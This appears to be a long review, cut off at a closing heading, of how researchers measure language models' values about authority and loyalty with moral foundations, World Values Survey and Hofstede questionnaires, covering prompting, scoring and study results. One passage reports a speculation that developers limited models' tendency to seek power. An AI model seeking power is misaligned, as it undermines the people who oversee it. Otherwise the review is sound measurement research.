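# Measuring language models' values about authority with moral foundations and cultural value surveys

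## Authority as a value, and the surveys that measure it in people

Psychologists and sociologists have surveyed people for decades about how much they value authority. They ask whether children should learn obedience, whether a soldier should follow an order he disagrees with, and how much a boss should consult the staff. In recent years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models and interpreted the answers as the models' values. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In a later stage called post-training, its developers use examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts to train it to reply like an assistant. Either stage could bias the model for or against authority, because the original text carries the attitudes of the people who wrote it, and post-training adds the preferences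 of those who chose the examples and gave the ratings.

The lean matters because people consult these systems about raising children, quarrels with managers and politics, and a model that consistently treated deference as a virtue (or as outdated) would push many conversations in the same direction. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, attribute the tendency of AI systems to mirror rich Western societies to Western-centred training data and a research community based mostly in developed countries. They warn that a cultural mismatch between a system and its users can cause misunderstandings and even worsen cultural tensions. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that builds a test for models from international survey data, wants evaluation to show whose values a system expresses, but cautions that a benchmark partly shapes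 what a model appears to be. That caution applies with some force to authority, because authority is defined differently across the three survey traditions that researchers have borrowed.

### Three meanings of authority

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, treats authority as a moral concern. They compared lists of virtues from many cultures, looking for concerns that were widespread and had a plausible evolutionary explanation, and arrived at five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes authority as a response to the old problem of getting along within a hierarchy. It lists bosses and respected professionals as present-day triggers, respect and fear as the typical emotions, and obedience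 and deference as the matching virtues.

The authority foundation also covers leaders' duties to their subordinates. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, pair the virtues of subordinates with the virtues of leaders, such as protection, and one of their authority items is whether "an authority failed to protect his/her subordinates". Outrage at an officer who abandons his men draws on this foundation just as much as outrage at a mutiny.

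The World Values Survey, an international survey run in waves since 1981, has two questions that bear on authority, though neither is about right and wrong in that sense. In one, interviewers read out changes that might happen in the near future, including "Greater respect for authority", and respondents say whether each would be good, bad, or something they don't mind. Since the question concerns a change, the answer depends partly on how much respect the respondent thinks there is already. The other question lists qualities that children can learn at home, including obedience, and respondents pick a limited number that they consider especially important. Choosing obedience can therefore mean leaving out independence, imagination or good manners.

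Power distance, a measure of national culture from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, is the degree to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect that power is unequal, at work and in other institutions. Researchers compute a country's index from a group's average answers and add a constant of their choosing, so a score is meaningful mainly in comparison with other countries' scores, as Masoud and colleagues explain.

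One person can easily appear to value authority on one of the three measures but not on another. Imagine a nurse who teaches her children to respect their teachers, thinks her country already defers far too much to officials, and expects the hospital's director to consult the ward before changing the shifts. Without contradicting herself, she would endorse the moral foundation, call more respect for authority a bad thing, and give answers that lower a group's power-distance score. A report that a language model "values authority" is similarly ambiguous until the reader knows which questionnaire the researchers used.

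### Liberals, conservatives and countries

Moral foundations scores attract so much interest because they correlate with people's politics. Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals and their rights. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding* foundations, which hold groups together through roles, duties and self-control. They predicted that American liberals would base their morality mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives would draw on all five more evenly.

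They tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant various considerations were to their moral judgments. In the second, 2,212 people in the United States also agreed or disagreed with moral statements. After adjustment for age, gender, income and education, people who were one standard deviation more conservative agreed more with the authority statements, by 0.62 standard deviations, and less with the statements about care (by 0.32) and fairness (by 0.43). The third study asked volunteers how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as making a rude gesture at a boss or slapping one's father (with his permission) in a comedy skit. Conservatives asked for substantially more than liberals did on the binding items.

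Instead of using a questionnaire, the fourth study counted words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, taking Unitarians as the liberal church and Southern Baptists as the conservative one. Words linked to authority made up 0.98% of the Baptist text and 0.46% of the Unitarian text. The counts alone would mislead, because they include words used to reject authority. One Unitarian preacher, for example, used the word "authority" to tell the congregation not to let any church or government authority dictate their beliefs. So raters who did not know where a passage came from read the most telling words in context and scored them from −1 (rejects the value) to 1 (supports it). The authority words averaged 0.78 in the Baptist sermons and 0.22 in the Unitarian ones.

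These are differences of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not call the binding concerns irrelevant. Graham and colleagues also point out that the split between individualizing and binding concerns does not match left and right everywhere. Communist movements have put the group far above the individual, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty. When a later study finds that a model has a "liberal" moral profile, it is using "liberal" in this mostly American sense.

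Differences between countries can be much larger. In raw counts from the World Values Survey (2024), 55.4% of United States respondents in 2017 called greater respect for authority a good thing and 12.1% called it a bad thing. In raw counts for Japan from 2019, 1.8% called it good and 80.6% bad (World Values Survey, 2023). In Sweden in 1996, 20.8% called it good and 57.7% bad, according to the survey catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* (King's College London, 2023) compares 24 countries on obedience in children. Only 3% of respondents in Japan and 12% in Britain chose it as especially important, compared with 56% in Egypt, 57% in Mexico and 58% in Nigeria.

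The Japanese figures do not fit easily with a common generalization in the moral foundations literature, repeated by Zangari and colleagues, that Eastern cultures spread their concern more evenly over the five foundations while Western ones favour care and fairness. "Eastern" may be too coarse a category, or a question about *more* respect for authority may measure something other than moral concern about authority. The two kinds of score cannot be used interchangeably.

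National answers also change with time and circumstances. In Britain, the share choosing obedience fell from 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022, according to King's College London, and it fell even among the oldest generation. Any comparison between a model and "British values" should therefore state the year of the survey data. Wealth and schooling also seem to matter. Heejung Park's analysis of 227,431 parents in 90 nations found that independence in children was more popular in countries with richer or more educated populations.

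### Reliability, validity and the people behind the norms

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists usually check one side of reliability by seeing whether people who score high on one item in a scale tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha expresses this as a number, normally between 0 and 1, and 0.70 is a common minimum. In the first study by Graham and colleagues, the three-item authority scale had an alpha of only 0.39, the lowest of the five scales. In the second study, the scale had more items and its alpha rose to 0.64.

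Longer scales are more reliable because the quirks of single items average out. Haidt, on the website of his book The Righteous Mind, calls scales with two items per foundation "extremely poor measures" and would not endorse a moral foundations questionnaire with fewer than 20 items. Combining foundations into one score has a similar effect. In *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality*, a study of children's films, the combined score for loyalty, authority and purity had an alpha of 0.89. This "binding" score is usually more reliable than an authority score, but it mixes respect for a boss with patriotism and chastity.

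Validity is harder to measure with one number. The authority scale includes an item on whether "the people involved were of the same rank or status". A respondent may mark it as highly relevant because she thinks juniors owe deference to seniors. She may also be thinking of a manager who bullies a trainee, where the difference in rank makes the cruelty worse, and then the item has recorded her concern with care. Psychologists check for this problem by testing whether the items cluster as the theory predicts and whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test whether the German items form six separate groups, whether each group is internally consistent, and whether authority scores rise with political conservatism.

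The questionnaire they are translating succeeds the original, which had two known weaknesses. Its scales often had low internal consistency (alphas ranged from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness in the work that Musa and colleagues review), and it worked poorly outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations, which psychology has studied most. The 2009 samples are typical of this focus, since they consisted of volunteers who had found a website, with 902 liberals and 264 conservatives in the first study.

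Mohammad Atari and colleagues built the successor, the MFQ-2, to overcome this. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that they drafted items with participants in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave the questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 nations. In that sample, reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 on a statistic closely related to alpha. Atari's team concede that even this sample contains only people educated enough to complete an online survey.

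For language models, the WEIRD problem affects both the questionnaire, whose items and norms may fit some populations better than others, and the model, if the text and the people that shaped it come from the same narrow part of the world. The reliability and validity figures above all describe human respondents, so an alpha computed on Americans is not evidence that a model's answers to the same items are consistent with each other.

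### Absolute score and relative weight

An authority score can be read on its own or against the respondent's other scores, and the two readings can disagree. The absolute score is how strongly someone endorses the authority items. The relative weight is how that endorsement compares with the same person's endorsement of care and fairness. Suppose two people fill in a moral foundations questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 6:

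| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Authority | Authority minus the average of care and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

A and B have identical authority scores. A has the profile that researchers associate with American liberals, with authority well below care and fairness, while B weighs the three equally, as strong conservatives tend to. A third person, who generally chooses high numbers, answers 5.8 for care, 5.8 for fairness and 4.5 for authority. This person rates authority one point higher than B does but gives it less relative weight, at −1.3.

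Real averages can look much like A's. Participants in *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* averaged 4.60 on the individualizing foundations and 3.28 on the binding ones, again on a scale from 1 to 6. In the study of children's films, the two cluster scores were almost unrelated across people (a correlation of −0.12), so you can't guess one from the other.

The theory is largely a claim about relative weight. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposes, as a first approximation, that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals, who rely on two foundations, and a fifth for conservatives, who rely on five. Later data are messier, but the 2009 taboo study shows why relative differences between foundations are often more reliable than absolute scores. After adjustment for religious attendance and other background, conservatives demanded slightly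 *more* money than liberals to violate care and fairness, the reverse of the prediction. The researchers suspect that conservatives are generally reluctant to trade any moral rule for money, which would raise all their scores. The gap between the two clusters of foundations was still wider among liberals, as predicted. Musa and colleagues therefore test relative and absolute differences as separate hypotheses, and papers on language models need to report both to give a full profile.

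### Endorsing authority and obeying it

Valuing authority in a survey answer is different from obeying a user, a developer or an institution, and the same distinction applies to people. Graham and colleagues describe ratings of moral relevance as "self-theories", or people's beliefs about how they judge, and note that their first three studies relied on hypothetical questions without social context or real consequences. In the item closest to obedience, respondents imagine being a soldier who disagrees with an order, then agree or disagree that they "would obey anyway because that is my duty". Even this answer is only a prediction of their own behavior. Measuring what people do under instruction takes a different kind of study, such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told ordinary people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

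A language model's survey answers about authority can differ from its actual obedience even more easily than a person's can, because post-training commonly teaches it to follow instructions whatever it would answer about parents, officers or tradition. A model that strongly disagrees with every statement in favour of obedience is still obeying the user who told it to complete the questionnaire. A model could equally agree that all children need to learn respect for authority and then refuse a user's request. The questionnaires also leave open which authority deserves respect, which is the central question when a user wants something the developer has ruled out.

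## How a questionnaire is put to a model and turned into a score

When a person fills in a questionnaire, a psychologist adds up the answers. With a language model, researchers must also decide whom the model should answer as, how to get a number from a program trained to write prose, and what to do when it declines to answer. Each choice can change an authority score, and some change what the score measures. One statement from the MFQ-30, the original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, illustrates this: "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

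### One statement at a time, or all at once

A researcher can open a new conversation for every statement, ask the statements one after another in a single conversation, or paste the whole questionnaire into one prompt. A model that gets each statement in a new conversation can't see its earlier answers, whereas a person filling in the whole questionnaire may remember how they answered the statements about compassion when they reach those about authority.

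*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) compared the three arrangements by having ten models predict how 7,530 Americans had rated social groups on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the ten, the single prompt brought the spread of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to the real spread than separate prompts did. Accuracy for individual people barely changed. The single prompt also takes one request instead of sixteen.

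Smaller models can't always answer a questionnaire when its statements are listed together. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, got no usable answers from any of their three Qwen models this way, so they asked about each statement separately. In their human sample of 1,282 Norwegians, people who scored high on authority also tended to score high on loyalty (a correlation of 0.67), but separate prompts can't show whether a model has the same tendency, because no answer can influence another.

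### Whom the model answers for

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the MFQ-2 and asked how well each statement "describes you or your opinions", so the answer at least takes the form of a statement about the model's own values. Other researchers don't specify whose views the answers should reflect. The neutral prompt in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tells the model only that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire and should reply with a single integer.

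Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, assign the model a role instead. Their prompt begins with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and continues with the World Values Survey's question about greater respect for authority. They repeat the survey questions with nine other descriptions, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and average the results.

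Americans and Japanese answer that question in nearly opposite ways, so the average human being has no obvious answer, and it is hard to say how a model should play this role. A model that followed the instruction literally should presumably land somewhere in the middle of the world's countries, but most of the GPT models in the study landed near northern and western Europe. Either they estimated the average badly or their own leanings affected their answers, and the study's design cannot distinguish the two.

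In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" in Hofstede's survey to make sure that the models would respond. The new wording asks for an estimate of other people's attitudes, which a model could give accurately without sharing them. The rewording is also uneven, so two scores from the same questionnaire rest on different kinds of question. The four questions behind the indulgence score all mention the average person, while the four behind the power-distance score rely only on a general instruction telling the model that it is "an average person answering a survey question".

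When the prompt makes the role more specific by naming a country, as in "born in Thailand and living in Thailand", the answers test how well the model can imitate people from that country. Success would show that the model knows about the country, but would give little evidence of how it treats authority when the prompt assigns no nationality.

A 5 on the statement about children can mean that the model endorses the statement, predicts that most people would, or is playing a character who would. Only the first is the model's own value in the ordinary sense, but papers often report all three as the model's values.

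### Number-only answers and refusals

Without instructions about format, many models would answer the statement about children with a balanced paragraph or decline to take a position. Researchers therefore tell them to reply with only a number or one of the listed options. Tao and colleagues kept revising this instruction for each question until the models reliably followed it.

Aksoy's instructions are the most forceful. They forbid explanations, apologies, notes and disclaimers, as well as the words "cannot", "unable", "instead", "as", "however", "it", "unfortunately" and "important". The last rule forbids "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt". These rules make refusing difficult, but they may also push the score towards agreement. The lowest answer option, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence, so a model that followed the last rule strictly could hardly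 choose it. Aksoy did not run the questionnaire without the rules, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

How often a model refuses depends partly on the wording of the instruction. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center to six open models, all now old, under instructions of varying strictness. Llama 2 7B refused about half the time, and most of the models refused less often when the instruction was stricter. A low refusal rate may therefore reflect only a strict instruction.

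Researchers must decide how to count any refusals that remain. Tao and colleagues recorded them as missing and removed every set of ten answers that contained one. GPT-3.5-turbo refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality is when prompted to answer as a Libyan, so that model's results don't include Libya. This also removed its answers about respect for authority in that role, although it had not refused that question. Dropping refusals is reasonable if they are rare and scattered, but models tend to refuse on sensitive subjects, so the remaining sets come disproportionately from roles that prompt fewer refusals.

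### From probabilities to a score

Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the next token should be a digit from 1 to 6, a researcher with access to these probabilities can see how likely each answer is. Andersen and Dichas took the probabilities of the six digits, ignored all other tokens, and rescaled the six probabilities to add up to 1. They then multiplied each answer by its probability and added the results to get the *expected score*, the average the model would reach over very many attempts.

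Suppose that two models assign these probabilities to the statement about children:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected score | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.85 | 4 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.85 | 6 |

For A, the sum is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.40 + 1.00 + 0.60 = 3.85, which is close to its likeliest answer, 4. B has the same expected score, but its probabilities have two peaks and its likeliest answer is 6. It would answer 4, the option nearest its expected score, only once in twenty attempts. A small change in B's probabilities can also change its likeliest answer substantially. If a tenth of the total probability moved from 6 to 2, B's expected score would fall to 3.45, but its likeliest answer would drop from 6 (strong agreement) to 2 (disagreement).

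Researchers who can't see the probabilities estimate the average by asking the same question many times. The results depend on a setting called temperature. At 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, at 1 it gives each answer with its original probability, and higher settings make the probabilities more even. Model A would average 4 at temperature 0, 3.85 at temperature 1 and 3.71 at temperature 2. Tao and colleagues used 0. Luther and Brown used 2 to try to imitate the variety of a population, and treated 20 runs as 20 respondents because Hofstede's manual requires at least 20. Aksoy ran every questionnaire 100 times per language.

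Reading the probabilities needs no repetition, but it cannot register a refusal. A model about to write "I don't have personal opinions" still assigns some probability to each digit, and the rescaling turns those probabilities into a score. Wang and colleagues found that the most likely first token differed from the answer the model went on to write in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B and up to 13% for the 70B version. The first token can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. One of the Norwegian models almost always answered "1" until Andersen and Dichas ended the prompt with the word for "Answer:".

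Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. They advise against token probabilities, which matched the human answers worse overall and often produced invalid results with models that reason before they reply. Restricting the model's output to the valid options worked better. But they tested how well a model predicts a described voter's answers, and they leave open whether the methods would rank the same when the aim is to evaluate the model itself. Token probabilities can also be hard to obtain, because some commercial providers reveal them only for the most probable tokens.

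The last step is to add or average the scores for the statements in each scale. The MFQ-30 has six statements per foundation, so an authority total can range from 6 to 36. If Model A treated all six authority statements like the one about children, its total would be 23.1 using expected scores and 24 using most likely answers. Model B's totals would be 23.1 and 36. Combining scores hides disagreement within the scale, since a model that strongly favours teaching children respect and strongly opposes a soldier's blind obedience can get the same total as one that is lukewarm about both.

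### Distance from a human sample

A score of 23.1 is hard to interpret without human scores to compare it with. The Norwegians averaged 22.0 on authority with a standard deviation of 4.5, so Models A and B are both about a quarter of a standard deviation above them. This *mean difference* is easy to understand and shows whether a model is more or less deferential than people are. But it ignores the spread of the answers, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. Averaging it over several foundations can also hide differences, because a care score above the human average can cancel out an authority score below it. Squaring the differences first prevents the cancelling but removes their direction.

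Aksoy compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages and found many statistically significant differences. Such significance tests call for some caution because repeated runs of one model are not separate people, and a researcher can make even a tiny difference significant by running the model more often.

The *squared Mahalanobis distance*, which Andersen and Dichas use, compares all five foundations at once and takes account of how they vary together in people:

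d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the model's five scores, μ is the list of human averages, and Σ is the table of human variances and covariances. If we use only authority and loyalty, a model one standard deviation above the Norwegian average on both has a d² of about 1.2, while a model one standard deviation above on authority and one below on loyalty has a d² of about 6.1. The second value is larger because people who score high on one usually score high on the other, which makes that combination much rarer. The ordinary straight-line distance would be the same for both models.

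The measure still reduces a whole profile to one number, so it cannot show which foundation is responsible for the gap. A low value is also weaker evidence of human-like morality than it seems. Someone who ticked 4 for every statement without reading them would score 24 on all five foundations. Given the Norwegian averages, spreads and correlations, that person's d² would be about 2.0. Gemma 4, the closest of the models whose answers depended on the statements, had a d² of 3.65 before steering. The Norwegians' own average is about 5, because d² measures distance from the average person and few people are average on every foundation.

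Andersen and Dichas used two control statements with obvious answers to guard against careless answering. They kept only models that passed at least as reliably as the human sample, in which 92.2% of people passed. Three of the six models failed, even though their flat profiles were close to the Norwegian average.

### The likeliest answer against many sampled ones

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested how much these choices matter on a full survey by varying them on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He had four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) answer in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. To reduce refusals, he made the questions less personal, for instance by replacing "your life" with "human life". Each conversation included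 all the questions and counted as one respondent.

The models either gave only a number or justified their answer step by step before giving one. They either chose the most likely next token each time (*greedy decoding*) or sampled one. Libovický rescaled the answers to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged their squared differences from the human means. On this measure, the United States differs from Britain by 0.009 and from Iran by 0.046.

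With English prompts and American respondents, sampling brought every model closer to people under both kinds of prompt. The change was largest for Mistral when it reasoned first, where the distance fell from 0.188 with greedy decoding to 0.022 with sampling. The greedy distance is four times that between Iranians and Americans, so a researcher who recorded only the likeliest answers would have concluded that Mistral's values were very unlike people's. The distance with sampling is about the same as that between Britons and Czechs.

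The result also depends on the measure. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions of answers instead of averages, so a model scores worse if it always picks the same option where people are divided. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, sampling moved its answers closer to Americans' by mean squared difference, which fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but further away by divergence, which rose from 1.71 to 2.99. Libovický found that mean squared difference needs about 100 samples to settle and divergence several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

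Both measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to have a bigger role in society is also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický therefore calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across conversations for the models, and summarised the overall strength of the correlations in one number. This number was 1.66 for Americans, the highest of the six countries. In English, six of the eight combinations of model and prompt exceeded 1.66, with Qwen reaching 3.33 when it gave only numbers. The exceptions were Llama 3 without reasoning (0.90) and Qwen with reasoning (1.52).

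The models' correlations differed from people's in pattern as well as strength. On a measure of the distance between two such patterns, no two countries were more than 0.95 apart, whereas the models were between 1.17 and 2.13 from Americans. Mistral, which had closely matched the American averages when it reasoned first and its answers were sampled, was at 1.62. Within each of its conversations, one answer predicted too many of the others, as if the conversations came from people with unusually consistent opinions.

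Part of this consistency may come from the procedure. Each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and a model trained to continue text coherently might keep giving answers that fit them. Asking each question in a new conversation would remove that influence, but also the correlations that Libovický wanted to measure.

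## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire: the weight models give to authority and loyalty

The MFQ-30 has six authority items, including the statement that all children need to learn respect for authority. In the first half of the questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with 15 statements. Each half has three items for each of the five foundations. The six answer options usually run from 0 to 5, although some researchers number them from 1 to 6.

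*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints the authority considerations, which are whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority, whether someone conformed to the traditions of society, and whether an action caused chaos or disorder. The other two authority statements concern a soldier's duty to obey orders he disagrees with and the different roles of men and women in society. Some of the loyalty items concern love of one's country, betrayal of one's group and pride in the country's history.

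The authority scale therefore covers much more than obedience. A model trained to avoid sexist remarks may reject the statement about men and women for reasons unrelated to officers or parents. If its answer to that item drops from 5 to 0, its authority average falls by 0.83 points. The loyalty scale has a similar problem, since one item is about pride in one's country's history and a language model has no country.

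Atari's team built the MFQ-2 to remedy the older questionnaire's weaknesses. It has 36 statements, drops the relevance ratings, and splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions). *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) is one of the newer studies that score the two separately. The split affects any comparison between authority and fairness, because someone who believes that hard workers deserve more may score high on proportionality and low on equality, with authority somewhere in between. Aksoy used the MFQ-2 and found that GPT-4o-mini's authority score did not differ significantly from people's. Many researchers, however, still give models the MFQ-30.

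The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, replace abstract principles with short scenes. In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders; in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Respondents rate how wrong the behavior is on a five-point scale. The full set has 132 scenes, according to *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and the vignettes' designers left out obviously political content and references to particular social groups. Some scenes show violations of a sixth foundation, liberty, and others show behavior that breaks only a social norm.

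A vignette score depends on how serious the chosen scene is. Someone can care strongly about respect for parents and still find a scene about a borrowed car trivial. Without human ratings of the same scenes, a low score for authority might mean only that the authority scenes are mild.

### The first profiles, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In one of the earliest studies, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that the models they tested resembled conservatives. They gave the MFQ-30 to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, all long obsolete, asking each question 50 times and keeping the most common answer. They then compared the five foundation scores with the averages of nine human groups (liberals, moderates and conservatives from each of three populations, which were anonymous internet users, American students and Korean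 students) and added up the five differences for each group.

The scores of DaVinci2, a large version of GPT-3, were closest to those of conservative internet users, at a distance of 1.23, and much further from those of liberal ones, at 4.03. PaLM's were closest to those of Korean conservatives. DaVinci2 matched conservatives even though it scored lowest on authority, because conservatives in these samples rate all five foundations fairly evenly, and so did DaVinci2. A model that distinguishes poorly between moral concerns will also give them similar ratings, so a flat profile is weak evidence of conservative values. DaVinci2's profile also changed somewhat when Abdulhai and colleagues put unrelated dialogue from books before the questions, with authority and care scores varying more than fairness and loyalty scores.

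They suggest that training on human feedback may make models' answers less like people's, because DaVinci3, which researchers believe had such training, was further from the human groups than DaVinci2. The distances they report only partly support this. DaVinci3 was further from its nearest group (1.82, against 1.23 for DaVinci2), but it was closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine groups and equally far from a sixth.

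Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023) published the second early set of scores in *DENEVIL*. They mainly studied whether models write text that violates moral principles, but they also gave the MFQ-30 to ten models, with five worked examples in each prompt. On a scale up to 100, authority scores ranged from 8.88 for Llama-30B to 60.00 for ChatGPT, and care scores ranged from 11.11 to 82.22. The last column below gives the authority score minus the average of the care and fairness scores, as a measure of authority's relative weight.

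| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Relative weight of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 11.1 | 28.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | −11.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 13.3 | −4.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 57.8 | 67.8 | 48.9 | 52.2 | −10.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 82.2 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 54.4 | −16.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 75.6 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 | −33.9 |
| ChatGPT | 81.1 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 | −13.3 |
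| People | 67.3 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 55.0 | −12.8 |

Llama-2-13B-chat's authority score is almost the same as people's, but its care score is so high that authority has less relative weight than it does for people. Llama-30B scores far lower than people on authority, but its relative weight for authority is slightly higher. A researcher could describe either model as more or less deferential than people, depending on which of the two columns they used.

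Duan and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT scored lower on authority, and speculate that OpenAI had deliberately limited the models' tendency to seek power. Text-davinci-003 was lower in both its authority score and the relative weight it gave authority. But ChatGPT had the highest authority score of the ten models, higher than people's, and gave authority about the same relative weight as people did. The explanation is also doubtful because a model that doesn't seek power for itself might be expected to defer to authority more.

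The chat models have higher authority scores than the two Llama models without post-training, but post-training may not be the cause, because the ten models also differ in size, generation, training data and developer. Only Llama-2-70B and its chat version clearly share a base model. Authority rose from 13.3 in the base model to 52.2 in the chat version, but every other foundation rose as well. The base model's fairness score of 3.3 suggests that it handled the questionnaire badly, since hardly anyone would sincerely rate nearly every consideration about fairness as irrelevant. The chat version may therefore have scored higher on authority because it had learned to answer questionnaires, rather than because it had learned to respect authority.

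The authority scores from Ji and colleagues measure how closely a model agrees with people, so GPT-4's 10.6 can't be compared with any of the figures in the table. The researchers asked models only to agree or disagree with each statement, and awarded points according to the average human rating. If people rate an authority statement at 2 out of 5 on average, a model that agrees gets 2 points and one that disagrees gets 3. A model can therefore earn a higher authority score by rejecting authority where people do.

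### Twenty-one models against an American baseline

Vignettes allow a more careful comparison, because Clifford and colleagues collected ratings from a nationally representative sample of Americans. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave the vignettes to 21 models from six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI). The models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even the strongest have since had several successors. He sent each vignette in a separate request and asked the model to rate it from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For most models he averaged ten answers, but where he could see the probabilities, he calculated an expected score from the three most likely ratings.

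For each developer and foundation, he then calculated the mean difference from the human ratings:

Δ(f, p) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ (s(q, p) − h(q))

Here f is the foundation, p is the developer, Q is the set of ratings for that foundation, s(q, p) is the rating that the developer's model gave to scene q, and h(q) is the average human rating of the same scene. If people rate two authority scenes 2.6 and 1.8 on average, and a model rates them 2.0 and 1.6, the differences are −0.6 and −0.2, and Δ is −0.4. The model's lower rating of the second scene doesn't count against the model, because people also found that scene milder.

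On average, the models rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong than Americans did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong, so a general reluctance to condemn can't explain the lower ratings. They still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. The largest gap was on loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated loyalty violations particularly low. Kirgis also found that most developers' models rated violations of mere social norms at about 0, whereas those from xAI and Meta rated them at least as wrong as people did.

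Kirgis conjectures that loyalty scores poorly because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee in the vignette may well be telling the truth about his company, and a model trained to value truthful statements could find little wrong with that. But the conjecture doesn't fit every scene. Ji and colleagues quote one in which a man secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. Fairness to the other contestants might excuse his vote, but a model that values honesty should judge him more harshly for the secrecy. Comparing loyalty scenes that involve telling the truth with scenes that don't would test the conjecture fairly directly, and Kirgis calls for further investigation.

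The models may also not distinguish loyalty from other moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models and finds that authority is the easiest foundation to separate from the others and loyalty the hardest. If a model treats betrayal mainly as a question of harm or fairness, it will rate a betrayal that hurts nobody as only slightly wrong. However, this would not explain the lower ratings for authority.

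Kirgis compared whole profiles by reducing each model's ratings to two coordinates that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The first coordinate mainly reflected loyalty. Models from the same developer tended to be close together, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5-Turbo formed their own group. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were nearer to the American baseline, as were all developers' smaller and earlier models. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from that baseline, in the direction of less concern about loyalty and authority and more about care, fairness and liberty.

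That drift is Kirgis's most striking result, but the evidence for it is rather thin. He infers it from a plot and doesn't relate it to a measured capability score. The plot may also leave out some of the data, since the main text describes 116 vignettes and 21 models, while the appendix on the plotting method gives 100 questions and 16 sets of responses. Kirgis names the small number of questions and responses as the greatest threat to his findings. He also notes that they depend on a single sample of Americans, and that his design can't show at which stage of training the differences arose.

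### The same pattern on the questionnaire

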